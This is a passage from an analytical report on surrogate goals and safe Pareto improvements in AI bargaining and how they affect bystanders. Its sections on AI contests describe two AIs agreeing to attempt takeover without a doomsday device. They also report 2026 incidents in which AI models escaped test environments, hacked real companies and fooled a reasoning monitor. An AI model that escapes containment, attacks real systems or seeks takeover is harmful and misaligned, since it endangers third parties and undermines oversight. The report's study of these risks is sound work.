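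The players lose nothing by including outsiders if the arrangement they like best also passes the outsiders' test. Aliceland and Bobbesia would choose leaders over militias anyway, because a clash of leaders is worth 1 to each of them and a fight between militias is worth −1. But if a clash of leaders were worth −2, they would prefer militias. Sticking to leaders for the inhabitants' sake would then lower each country's payoff by 1 whenever both made a demand, or by 1/16 on average. Both countries would still be better off than with armies.

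An arrangement can pass the test without being the best one for outsiders. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a scheme in which the commissions choose symbolic moves, which the countries then turn into real outcomes according to an agreed rule. If both commissions demand the desert, the rule could be that both countries stay at home, which is worth 1 to each. Or the countries could toss a coin for the desert, which is worth 2 to the winner and 0 to the loser, and so also 1 on average. The inhabitants lose nothing if both countries stay at home and 1 if the countries toss a coin. Both rules pass, because either result is much better than losing 10 in a war, but staying at home is better for the inhabitants and worth the same to the countries on average.

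Economists often take account of harm to outsiders by subtracting it from the total gain. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of AI agents that operate people's online accounts, does this. If a user, an AI agent and a platform cooperate, they create a surplus V. Their activity also has a cost K, which covers harm to the platform and to third parties from things like fraud and leaks of private data. The net value is V − K. The cost is

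K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i),

where ρ₀ is the initial risk, i is the investment on the agent's side, and ρ₁ measures how well that investment reduces the risk. If ρ₀ is 10 and ρ₁ is 1, an investment of 4 reduces the cost from 10 to 2.

In the desert, subtraction and the inequality can give opposite answers. Suppose the countries use militias only when both demand the desert. They gain 2 each and the inhabitants lose 2, so the net gain is 2 if their payoffs can be compared. This is acceptable under subtraction but violates the inequality. But subtraction also allows the countries to prevent a war despite the arms dealer's objection. By sending leaders, they gain 4 each, while the inhabitants gain 10 and the arms dealer loses 2, for a net gain of 16. An inequality for each outsider prevents the countries from gaining at the inhabitants' expense, but it also lets the arms dealer block peace.

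### Choosing a baseline

Whether an arrangement counts as harming outsiders depends on what we compare its outcomes with. The outsider-inclusive SPI compares each outcome with what would have happened without the arrangement. We could instead compare it with a world in which the two countries had no dispute, or with what outsiders have a right to.

| | War as it would have been | No dispute at all | The inhabitants' right to refuse annexation |
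|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders only | Average gain of 0.625, never a loss | Average loss of 0.375 | Violated if one country annexes the desert |
| Militias | Average loss of 1.25, never a gain | Average loss of 2.25 | Violated if one country annexes the desert |

If the dispute would have happened anyway, the right baseline for judging the arrangement's effects is the war that would have occurred without it. The inhabitants still lose 1 when a single leader claims the desert, but they would have lost the same to a single army, so the loss is caused by the countries' desire for oil rather than by the arrangement.

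However, countries may have a dispute only because the arrangement makes it less damaging to them. In the numerical example of proxy war above, both governments would have stayed out if they had had to fight each other directly. If the same were true of Aliceland and Bobbesia, the alternative to sending leaders would be peace rather than war. Even the leaders-only arrangement would then harm the inhabitants, by lowering their average payoff from 0 to −0.375.

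Countries can also manipulate the war baseline. If they equipped their armies with weapons that would do the inhabitants 20 units of harm instead of 10, a fight between militias, which does them 12, would now count as an improvement. Compared with no dispute, the militia fight would still count as a harm of 12.

Rights can rule out arrangements that pass both of the other tests. Suppose Aliceland annexes the desert and spends some of the oil money on hospitals, so that the inhabitants' payoff is +1. They are better off than they would have been with a war or with no dispute. But if they have a right to decide who governs them, Aliceland has still violated it. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets that include AI agents, treats some rights similarly. Reallocating rights that have a price can count as an improvement if no one's welfare falls, but the paper holds protected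 rights fixed.

A standard based on outsiders' rights can also permit agreements that leave some outsiders worse off than war would. An arms dealer earns less if two countries don't fight, but she has no right to a war, so by this standard she can't object to peace.

In *Efficiency and Future Generations* (2018), the philosopher John Broome discusses a similar problem with greenhouse gases. In theory, the world could cut emissions without leaving anybody worse off than under business as usual, though people who benefit from a better climate might have to compensate those who pay for the cuts. Broome points out that this would not correct the injustice that emitters do to the people they harm, but he thinks such improvements are still worth pursuing because they require no sacrifice and are therefore easier to achieve than the best response. Similarly, sending leaders instead of armies may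 not give the inhabitants everything they are entitled to, but it is worth pursuing because it removes the risk of losing 10.

### Who belongs on the list

Any bystander the outcome affects is a third party, and for a war over oil that could include drivers all over the world. If each of them can block an arrangement, almost nothing will pass. Suppose an arrangement has a 99% chance of leaving any given outsider no worse off, and these chances are independent. With 100 outsiders, the chance that it harms none of them is about 37%. With 500, it is less than 1%.

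Combining people into groups makes the list shorter but can hide losses. The "inhabitants" of the desert might be 100 people, 90 of whom gain 1 each from an arrangement while the other ten lose 5 each. The group gains 40 in total, even though the ten who lose may live in a village that is now in ruins. There is a good case for checking smaller groups or individuals when the losses are serious, such as death or the loss of a home, but this matters less for a tiny change in the price of oil.

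Future people raise a different problem, because a war would change who meets whom and when they have children, so who exists later would depend on what the countries did. Broome shows that comparing only the people who exist under both alternatives can produce a circular ranking. Suppose that Ana has a hard life and Ben a good one under arrangement A, Ben has a hard life and Cal a good one under B, and Cal has a hard life and Ana a good one under C. Only Ben exists under both A and B, and he prefers A. Likewise, Cal is the only person who exists under both B and C, and he prefers B, while Ana is the only person who exists under both C and A, and she prefers C.

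Broome's solution is to compare the resources available to future people, not their lives. In the simplest version, an improvement must satisfy the usual Pareto test for present people and leave future people with at least as much of every good in total. For the desert, this could mean leaving at least as much clean groundwater and grazing land as there would have been without the arrangement. The test is workable, but it doesn't guarantee anything to any particular future person.

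AI agents could also belong on the list if their welfare matters morally, which is uncertain. In *Post-AGI Economies*, whether an economy is efficient depends partly on the status assigned to each artificial agent. A welfare subject's own welfare counts, whereas a delegate is not counted separately and the resources it uses are attributed to its principal.

Suppose an AI agent manages the desert's wells for a village. It would survive a war, but if both countries send their leaders, they will agree to replace it with another system. If the agent is only a delegate, the village may lose a little from the replacement, but this loss is trivial compared with the benefit of avoiding a war. If the agent is a welfare subject and replacement is bad for it, the arrangement fails the test, however much everyone else gains.

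The commissions could be AI agents too. They are not outsiders, because they do the bargaining, but whether a change is an SPI depends only on the welfare of the countries they represent. The leaders-only instructions make an agent treat a clash of leaders as −3, although the clash is worth 1 to its country. If the agent's welfare followed the payoffs in its instructions, the clash would be as bad for it as a war, also worth −3, so it would not share its country's gain. There is no established way to tell whether such a number corresponds to anything an AI system experiences.

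Giving every AI agent a place on the list would also invite abuse, because agents are easy to copy. Bobbesia could deploy a thousand agents designed to prefer that Bobbesia get the desert, and each could block any arrangement that made this less likely. This is a reason to treat agents as delegates when their preferences merely repeat their principals'. The agent that manages the wells might have a stronger claim, since its possible interest in continuing to exist is its own. If the countries can easily protect that interest, for example by keeping the agent running elsewhere, they don't need to settle its moral status first.

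## What happens to bystanders when a surrogate threat or contest is carried out

A surrogate threat has no physical effect if the target gives in. If Bob's agent refuses, Alice has to carry out the threat, and the effect on other people depends on the surrogate Bob chose.

### What a surrogate has to be

A surrogate threat has to be credible, harmless to the target, and take as many of the threatener's resources as the default threat. The surrogate goal also has to be separate from the target's original goals. Baumann gives the example of a person who fears death and adopts "prevent murder" as her surrogate goal. A single death threat would then target both goals, so the surrogate would not deflect threats from the original one.

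These conditions concern only the threatener and the target, so an outcome can meet them even if it ruins a stranger. Suppose Bob tells his agent to consider a fire in his neighbor Carla's shed exactly as bad as $100 of negative advertising. Bob has no use for the shed, so a fire there wouldn't hurt him or his business. Alice would have to pay someone $100 to start it, and she can read the agent's instructions to check that Bob is serious. If the agent refuses her demand and Alice carries out the threat, Carla loses her shed.

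Bob probably wouldn't do this, partly because of the conditions themselves. If he cares about Carla, a fire in her shed harms something he cares about. Arson is also a crime, so it would really cost Alice more than $100, and she would go back to advertising. But these protections don't cover harms that are legal and fall on people Bob doesn't care about.

Choosing a surrogate that almost never occurs, such as Baumann's platinum sphere, probably helps protect bystanders, since few people depend on such things. But rare events can still harm bystanders, as nuclear explosions do.

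### Who bears the cost

The literature on surrogate goals doesn't compare candidates by their effects on outsiders, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Surrogate | What the threatener gives up | Likely effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Burning banknotes | Money | A tiny gain, spread over everyone who uses the currency |
| Destroying equipment or wasting computing power | Goods or electricity | Pollution, and less for others to use |
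| Making a platinum sphere | The use of the platinum, and the cost of casting it | Higher platinum prices if the sphere is large |
| Burning a flag or a holy book | Little money, perhaps some reputation | Distress to everyone who reveres it, and sometimes violence |

Burning money is the least harmful of these. When Alice burns $100 in banknotes, she destroys only paper. The goods she could have bought remain available to other people, whose money buys very slightly more. An AI agent would be more likely to send cryptocurrency to an address that nobody controls, which has a similar effect on other holders of the currency. A firm that burns $10 million may hurt its staff and creditors, but it would have spent the same amount on the default threat.

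Destroying equipment deprives other people of something they could have used. Wasting electricity also causes pollution. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, $1 million buys 12.5 million kilowatt-hours. At 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, generating it emits 5,000 tonnes. If each tonne does $100 of damage, other people lose $500,000 when the threatener wastes $1 million. That could still be better for them than having the default threat carried out, which might have meant cutting off a city's power.

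Symbols are the most dangerous candidates for surrogate goals because millions of people share the same symbol, and an attack on it hurts all of them, whoever the threatener had in mind. Baumann tentatively suggests that people who react strongly to the burning of flags or holy books may already have something like a surrogate goal, which stands in for the success of their country or religion. In 2011, after a pastor in Florida burned a Quran, a mob in the Afghan city of Mazar-i-Sharif killed seven United Nations workers who had nothing to do with the burning.

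### When the stakes rise

Baumann's platinum sphere has a fixed size, so someone who wants to make a bigger threat might threaten to kill the target as well as to create the sphere. Baumann therefore suggests an unbounded surrogate, for instance one in which the agent minds a larger sphere more than a smaller one. A threatener who wants to raise the stakes can then threaten to create a bigger sphere.

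Any side effect of the surrogate therefore grows with the stakes. The original sphere would weigh about 880 kilograms, roughly half a percent of the platinum mined worldwide each year. A sphere twice as wide would need eight times as much platinum, about 7 tonnes, and one ten times as wide would take about five years of the world's production. Manufacturers use platinum in catalytic converters and some cancer drugs, so a threatener who bought that much would hurt many people.

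Another disadvantage of the sphere is that the threatener can melt it down afterwards and sell the metal, so making it costs much less than the platinum is worth. If casting the sphere, keeping it for a year and melting it down costs 5% of its value, the threatener needs $20 of platinum for every $1 it loses. Matching a default threat that costs $100 million would take $2 billion of platinum. At $1,500 an ounce, that is about 41 tonnes, nearly a quarter of a year's production.

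An unbounded surrogate can still be better for outsiders than a bounded one, because default threats also do more damage as they get bigger. Suppose a threatener spends s dollars, and each dollar harms outsiders by d if it goes on the default threat and by e if it goes on the surrogate. If the surrogate has a limit of c dollars and the threatener spends the rest on the default threat, outsiders lose

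e × c + d × (s − c).

If the surrogate has no limit, outsiders lose e × s. For example, if d = 0.5, e = 0.1 and the stake is $1 million, they lose $460,000 with a limit of $100,000 and $100,000 with no limit. Outsiders are better off without a limit whenever the surrogate does them less harm per dollar than the default threat.

A surrogate that harms bystanders less than the default threat in a small dispute may harm them more in a large one. For example, a threatener who buys a little platinum barely affects its price, but one who buys a lot can cause a shortage. Suppose the default threat costs bystanders 50 cents for each dollar at stake, while the surrogate costs them s²/1,000,000 dollars when the stake is s dollars. At a stake of $100,000, the surrogate does $10,000 of harm and the default threat does $50,000. At $1 million, the surrogate does $1 million of harm and the default threat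 does $500,000. Burning money is much less prone to this problem, though a threatener who burned a large share of a small country's currency could disrupt its economy.

### Threatening to do good

Baumann describes a variant of surrogate goals in which the target's agent tries to prevent something the target would welcome, so carrying out the threat has a good result. He presents this as a benefit to the target, but it could also benefit outsiders. Bob could tell his agent to treat a $100 donation to the local hospital as just as bad as $100 of negative advertising. Alice would then threaten to donate the money unless Bob left the market. If the agent refused and Alice carried out her threat, she would lose $100, Bob would lose nothing and the hospital would gain $100.

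Baumann calls the variant brittle. One difficulty is that Alice might like the hospital. If she values each dollar it receives at 40 cents, donating $100 costs her only $60, and she would have to donate about $167 to lose as much as she would by advertising. She might also gain a reputation for generosity. Bob could choose a cause that Alice doesn't care about, but he would have to know her tastes, as would anyone else using the same surrogate.

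The agent might also start opposing donations that have nothing to do with threats. Baumann proposes a trigger that makes the agent mind the outcome only when it results from a threat. The agent then has to tell threats apart from ordinary trade, which Baumann thinks is quite difficult. "I'll give the hospital $100 unless you leave the market" is a threat to this agent, while "I'll give the hospital $100 if you do too" is a charitable offer. If the agent confuses the two, the hospital could lose more in ordinary donations than it gains from failed threats.

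### What the experiments measured

Oesterheld and colleagues tested how well an agent can confine a surrogate goal to threats. GPT-4 drafted their 101 scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. The default threat is to spread damaging rumors about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the money the company would have spent on spreading them. Each scenario also includes a pointless threat that the agent should ignore, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

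The experimenters asked each model about each scenario 20 times and recorded how often it gave in. They scored each method by the average squared difference between the model's rate for surrogate threats and its original rate for default threats. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about three percentage points.

The experiments compared four methods: a single prompt with instructions, fine-tuning, the three-prompt procedure, and a version of that procedure with a model fine-tuned to translate surrogate threats into ordinary ones. The last three all did much better than the single prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. It worked better when the model learned from its own earlier answers than when it learned from those of the more capable GPT-4. In the three-prompt procedure, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate, which left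 usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The experimenters also wrote 1,216 scenarios to look for side effects, in which somebody's money might burn but nobody is making a threat. In 266, someone plans to burn the money on purpose, and in the other 950 the danger is accidental. The three-prompt procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The single prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10 when they didn't. The fine-tuned models' choices changed by about 9 points.

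Fine-tuning and the three-prompt procedure had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The single prompt lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores but not GPT-4's, apparently because Claude 3 Opus refused to answer more often.

The scenarios without threats come closest to testing for harm to outsiders. An agent that cares too much about burning money might save banknotes from a fire when it should be helping people. But Oesterheld and colleagues measured only whether the model's choice changed, not whether the change left anyone worse off. If the surrogate had been hospital donations, a change of 9 points could have meant that the model opposed many ordinary donations.

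They didn't measure harm to outsiders in the threat scenarios either. Their template has places for what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, how much this would harm the target, and what the target would lose by giving in, but none for harm to anyone else. The standard prompt tells the model to work only for its user and adds, "Do not consider the values and preferences of other agents." This makes sense in a test of whether a model responds consistently, but a real-world agent with the same instruction would have no reason to choose a surrogate that spares bystanders.

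One label in the data marks the 69 of 101 scenarios in which carrying out the default threat would be morally wrong for reasons beyond the target's economic loss, such as violence, lies or lawbreaking. The label doesn't distinguish harm to outsiders from physical harm to the target, and the experimenters used it only to test whether a model trained on those 69 scenarios would behave correctly in the other 32.

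The scenarios printed in the paper suggest that outsiders would often gain. In one, an airline threatens to cancel its flights between Miami and Fairbanks unless the Miami airport cuts its landing fees by $30,000. Canceling the route would cost the airline $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million, and would strand passengers who have no part in the negotiation. If the airline burned $100,000 instead, those passengers would keep their flights. In another, the US government threatens an exporter with sanctions that could severely affect the local economies where the exporter operates. The sanctions would cost the government $6 million, and burning that sum instead would spare those economies.

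In other scenarios, outsiders depend on the target refusing. A crime syndicate threatens to force Alice Garcia out of her home unless she stops helping the police. If she gives in, her neighbors are less safe. An agent that gave in to surrogate threats three percentage points more often than to default threats would give in 30 more times in every 1,000 cases. That error would hurt the neighbors, even though burning money does them no harm.

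### Contests between champions and machines

A simulated contest replaces an actual fight, so bystanders may gain much more than they do when Alice burns money instead of advertising. DiGiovanni mentions two historical precedents. One is single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies. The other is "counting coup", a practice among Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which a warrior could win honor by touching an enemy and getting away unharmed.

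A surrogate contest protects bystanders only if the loser accepts the result. In the Bible, Goliath proposes that whichever side loses the duel will serve the other. After David kills him, the Philistines run away instead, and the Israelites pursue and kill them. An agreement between AI agents could be easier to enforce if each can verify what the other will do, but bystanders would still depend on that enforcement without controlling it.

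DiGiovanni also gives an example in which the parties only limit the fight. Two AIs, A and B, are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands half the influence over those values. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the negotiation fails. Each AI would then try to take over, and B would set off the device. Under the safe Pareto improvement, both make the same demands but agree that if the negotiation fails, they will "attempt takeover, without any doomsday devices".

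Humans have no part in this agreement, but they gain from it if the device would have killed them. They still face two AIs trying to seize power. As an invented example, suppose humans lose 100 if the device goes off. Without it, they lose 20 from the fighting and 40 from living under whichever AI wins, so the agreement reduces their loss from 100 to 60. If the AIs also simulated the fight and honored the result, humans might avoid the loss of 20, but they would still lose 40 from the winner's rule. Someone who thought life under the winner would be worse than extinction would not count the agreement as a gain.

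Even the saving of 20 is doubtful. A simulated takeover can settle which AI gives way to the other, but humans have not agreed to honor the result. If they still control armies, power stations and data centers, the winner would have to take these from them in reality. The simulation may therefore prevent a fight between the two AIs without preventing one between the winner and everyone else.

### Keeping a simulation contained

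Some contests involve no risk of this kind because nobody has to attack anything. The parties can draw lots, or have a program they both trust calculate who would have won. In other contests, AI agents might attack each other's defenses inside a closed copy of a computer network, which protects bystanders only if the contest stays inside the copy.

Several AI companies found in 2026 that their models had got out of their test environments. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it,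 and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of its records.

Evidence that the systems were real did not reliably stop the models. One investigated at length and concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but when Anthropic reran the exercise from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic also edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

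In a later recreation of such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Other companies had similar failures. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. A testing partner had given the model internet access by mistake, according to CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* describes the breach as the third case in recent weeks of an AI model improperly accessing another company. Google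 has since confirmed that its models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as *The Indian Express* reported in September.

The incidents happened during tests in which no model was bargaining or taking part in an agreed contest, so they are evidence only about containment. They were also rare. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, while its first search alone covered about 141,000 transcripts. These figures don't measure how often a model misbehaved once it had reached the internet. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents.

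A simulated war would share some features of these tests. The agents would have instructions to attack, and they would expect to be in a realistic simulation. The more realistic the simulation, the harder it would be for an agent to notice that it was no longer inside it. Human supervisors might not notice either. Anthropic found that one kind of automated monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was a simulation.

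Rivals would also have a motive to cause real damage, which was absent from the tests. An agent losing the simulated war could help its principal by damaging the other side's real systems, which could also harm a hospital that used them. A lottery avoids this danger, but the parties first have to agree on each side's chance of winning. If they can't agree, they may want a realistic trial of strength to settle the odds, and that trial would also have to be contained.

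## When threats move to people and agents without protection

Protecting one target can affect other people even if nobody carries out a threat, because it changes whom a threatener picks. If Bob becomes a less rewarding target, Alice may instead threaten the shopkeeper next door, who had no say in how Bob set up his agent. She may leave the shopkeeper alone if Bob becomes more rewarding to threaten. The literature on surrogate goals mostly considers one threatener and one target, so the model below is original to this report.

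### How a threatener chooses

Suppose Alice can threaten only one of the town's five shopkeepers, and picks the one for whom this value is highest:

(chance of concession × gain) − (chance of refusal × cost of carrying out the threat).

A concession is worth 10 to Alice, carrying out a threat costs her 4, and every shopkeeper concedes half the time. Threatening any shopkeeper is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 to her, so she picks one at random. A threatened shopkeeper loses 10 by conceding and 30 if Alice carries out the default threat, which averages to 20. Each shopkeeper has a one-in-five chance of being threatened, so each expects to lose 0.2 × 20 = 4.

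Now Bob commits his agent to conceding only 30% of the time. A threat against him is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2 to Alice, so she threatens one of his four neighbors instead. Each neighbor now expects to lose 5. Bob's expected loss falls by 4, and his neighbors' combined expected loss rises by 4.

Suppose Bob instead adopts a surrogate goal, and Alice loses 3.6 if she carries out the surrogate threat. His agent still concedes half the time, so threatening him is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3.6 = 3.2 to Alice. She therefore always threatens Bob rather than his neighbors.

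| | Value to Alice of threatening Bob | Bob's expected loss | Each neighbor's expected loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Bob concedes 30% of the time | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Bob's surrogate costs Alice 3.6 | 3.2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Protection therefore hurts outsiders if it repels threats and helps them if it attracts threats. Bob's interests conflict with theirs. With the surrogate, he expects to lose 5 instead of 4, because threats that used to go to his neighbors now come to him. He would gain only if the default threat caused more than 40 units of damage.

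If four of the five shopkeepers protect themselves by committing to concede 30% of the time, the fifth faces every threat and expects to lose 20. If all five make this commitment, a threat is still worth 0.2 to Alice, and each shopkeeper expects to lose 4.8. This is more than they would expect to lose with no commitments, because Alice carries out more threats. All five would have to concede less than about 28.6% of the time for her to have no reason to threaten anyone. If all five adopt the surrogate instead, she chooses at random again and each expects to lose 1.

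### When the threatener can pursue everyone

Threats move between targets only if Alice has to choose among them. This table gives the chance that an unprotected shopkeeper receives a threat, depending on how many of the five she can pursue.

| Targets Alice can pursue | Nobody has protection | Bob repels threats | Bob attracts threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 50% |
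| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If she can pursue all five, she threatens anyone she expects to profit from. Bob's commitment to conceding 30% of the time then no longer harms his neighbors, but it doesn't protect him either, because she still expects a profit of 0.2. His surrogate reduces his expected loss from 20 to 5 but doesn't help his neighbors.

An AI agent could write thousands of threats at once, but it may not have the resources to carry them out. If it threatens 1,000 targets and half refuse, carrying out those threats takes 500 × 4 = 2,000 units of resources. An agent with less than that has to choose its targets, and protecting one target can then move threats to another.

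### Making a surrogate neutral

Baumann calls a change to a target's goals threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. He recommends neutral changes, which in the model above also leave the neighbors' risk unchanged.

It is hard to keep the cost of the surrogate threat equal to that of the default threat, though. Baumann notes that better mining technology could make his platinum sphere cheap to create, while heavy demand for platinum elsewhere could make it expensive. The cost may also differ between threateners. He suggests a "surrogate goal function", which picks a different surrogate for each set of circumstances so that its cost matches that of the default threat. For example, Bob's agent could mind the burning of a sum equal to what the advertising campaign would cost that week.

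DiGiovanni proposes a surrogate threat that is slightly less harmful for Alice to carry out than the default threat, which gives her a reason to use it. This proposal relies on a property called concession equivalence. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if the target is equally likely to concede to a surrogate threat and to an equally credible default threat that is α times as harmful for the threatener to carry out. In the second case above, α is 4 / 3.6, or about 1.11. The target can have this property without changing its preferences, as long as it reliably responds this way.

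An α above 1 compensates Alice for the risk that Bob is bluffing. Suppose a bluffing target never concedes to surrogate threats. If Alice thinks there is a 3% chance that Bob is bluffing, she expects him to concede 48.5% of the time, and at a cost of 3.6 the surrogate threat is worth about 3 to her, the same as the default threat. If she thinks the chance is 10%, the surrogate threat can cost her at most 2.73 to be worth as much as the default, which makes α about 1.47. Threatening Bob would then be worth 3.64 to a threatener with no doubts, well above the 3 she could expect from threatening his neighbors.

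DiGiovanni argues that a concession-equivalent policy is at least approximately a safe Pareto improvement, because the threatener switches to the surrogate threat and has almost no reason to demand more. This argument assumes everything else stays fixed, including whom she threatens. If all targets were identical, even a tiny discount would bring every threat to Bob. Real targets differ, so a tiny discount would probably move few threats and a large one would move more.

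Bob can give Alice a reason to prefer the surrogate without drawing threats away from his neighbors. He could set its cost at exactly 4 and have his agent concede slightly less often to default threats, an option that Oesterheld and colleagues mention. If it concedes to them 48% of the time, the default threat is worth 2.72 to Alice and the surrogate threat is worth 3, the same as a threat against anyone else. Bob then expects to lose 1, and his neighbors still expect to lose 4 each, so no shopkeeper is worse off. But a threatener who doesn't understand the surrogate, or doesn't believe in it, will value a threat against Bob at 2.72 and threaten a neighbor instead.

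### When the target doesn't know the threatener's costs

To choose a neutral surrogate, Bob has to know how much Alice would lose if each threat were carried out, and she may be the only one who knows. In Baumann's 2019 model of this problem, a threatener demands R from a target. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses T and the threatener receives θ, which only the threatener knows. θ can be positive if, for example, the threatener gains more from a reputation for keeping its word than it loses by carrying out the threat. The target gives in if R is less than T multiplied by the chance that θ is at least zero.

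A surrogate goal gives the threatener two options, worth θO for the original threat and θS for the surrogate. The threatener uses the surrogate if θS is greater than θO. If p is the chance that the threat will be carried out, the target gains

p × T × P(θS > θO).

The target also loses bargaining power, because a threat that is easier to carry out puts more pressure on it. Baumann estimates this loss as half the average of max(θS − θO, 0), multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that represents how credible the threat is.

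In his example, θO and θS are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and μ is the amount by which the surrogate is better for the threatener on average. His formulas give these results:

| μ | Threats that go to the surrogate | Average improvement for the threatener |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 92% | 2.05 |

A target that wants to deflect nearly all threats must therefore give up substantial bargaining power. Baumann concludes that for some values of T, p and credibility, no surrogate is worth adopting, though one may still be worthwhile if the harm it prevents is very large.

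The last column of the table, which measures how much more attractive the target has become, also matters to outsiders, although Baumann doesn't discuss this. Even if the surrogate is neutral on average, with μ = 0, the threatener gains 0.56 because she can use whichever threat suits her better. As long as the target responds to default threats as it did before, a surrogate goal can't make it less attractive, and uncertainty makes it more attractive. If threateners have to choose among targets, this should draw threats away from people who have no surrogate.

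Baumann includes third parties' reactions among the costs that only the threatener knows. Suppose a smear campaign against Bob would cost Alice 3.6 in advertising and another 0.4 in customers who stop buying from her in disgust. If Bob's surrogate goal is to prevent Alice from burning her own money, she can threaten to do that instead without losing customers. Setting the surrogate at 3.6, to match the advertising, would unintentionally make Bob a better target, because carrying out the threat would cost Alice 0.4 less. To be neutral, he would have to set it at 4.0, but Alice may know better than he does how much business she would lose.

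The reactions can also make the surrogate threat worse for Alice to carry out. If it involves burning a flag, public anger could hurt her more than running the smear campaign would, and she would go back to the default threat.

### Relatives and allies with different surrogates

The same model applies to Baumann's case of a threatened woman whose relatives also want her to live. Suppose each of them has a different surrogate goal. Together the family would pay 20 to save her, while she alone would pay 10, and each demand succeeds half the time. A death threat that costs 4 to carry out is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 to the threatener. A threat against her private surrogate goal is worth 3 if it also costs 4, or 3.2 if it costs 3.6. The threatener will therefore choose the death threat, so her surrogate goal won't protect her and her relatives will still fear losing her. If the whole family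 shared a surrogate goal, a threat against it could also be worth 8.

Baumann notes that agents whose goals overlap only partly may not want to share a surrogate, because they could lose resources to threats that would otherwise have targeted somebody else. Suppose 50 firms tell their agents to prevent the burning of money, without limiting this to threats addressed to their own firm. Someone who threatens to burn $1 million to extort one firm then also has leverage over the other 49, which would have been outsiders to the dispute before they adopted the surrogate.

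Baumann proposes assigning surrogates so that any two agents' surrogates are as close together or far apart as their original goals. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves distances isometric. Agents would have to agree on the mapping, which is difficult because the choice of surrogates is arbitrary and the agents may be unable to communicate.

They may also have reasons to depart from it. An agent might choose a rare surrogate to avoid threats aimed at other people. Or it might choose a common one if the agents that share it are powerful enough to prohibit threats against it. Threateners might then turn to people outside the group, as they do when Bob repels threats in the model above.

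### Hidden and visible car trackers

Research on car theft offers some of the best evidence of whether protection moves crime to other victims. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If a thief takes the car, the police can switch on the transmitter and follow the signal. In the United States, any owner in a covered area could buy one, and nothing on the outside of the car showed that it was there.

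*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack, a hidden car tracker, became available, while other crimes hardly changed. Ayres and Levitt estimated that three Lojacks in a central city prevented about one theft a year, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary by NBER, an American economics research organization. Theft also fell in the rest of the state, though less steeply, so thieves don't seem to have simply moved out of the cities. Lojack owners received less than 10% of the total benefit. The rest went mostly to other car owners, whose cars were safer because thieves couldn't tell which ones had trackers.

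In Mexico, Ford arranged to be the only carmaker that offered Lojack. It installed the device for free in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to compare theft rates before and after the program began, allowing for existing trends in each state. Ford charged the same price across the country, so buyers had little reason to cross state lines for a protected car.

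The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 thefts a year. But thieves stole about 22 more cars of the same models each year in states without Lojack, which offset 18% of the reduction. Theft of these models rose by 156% in the nearest of those states but did not rise significantly farther away.

The total displacement could be larger or smaller than 18%. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear change in thefts of other models, but the estimates are imprecise. In states without Lojack, thefts of other models rose by an estimated 42 a year, with a standard error of 49, so the data are consistent with either no displacement to those cars or substantial displacement. In an earlier version of the study, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), he concluded that additional thefts in neighboring states offset most of the thefts the program prevented.

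The 2008 paper also explains why the same device had opposite effects in the two countries. A thief weighs the money from a stolen car against the chance of prison and the time and equipment the theft takes. Suppose a stolen car is worth 10 to him, prison is as bad as losing 20, and each attempt uses time and equipment worth 6. He fails and goes to prison 10% of the time with an ordinary car and 60% of the time with a tracked one. The expected value of an attempt is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 6 = 1 for an ordinary car and −14 for a tracked one. If the thief can tell them apart, he steals the ordinary car.

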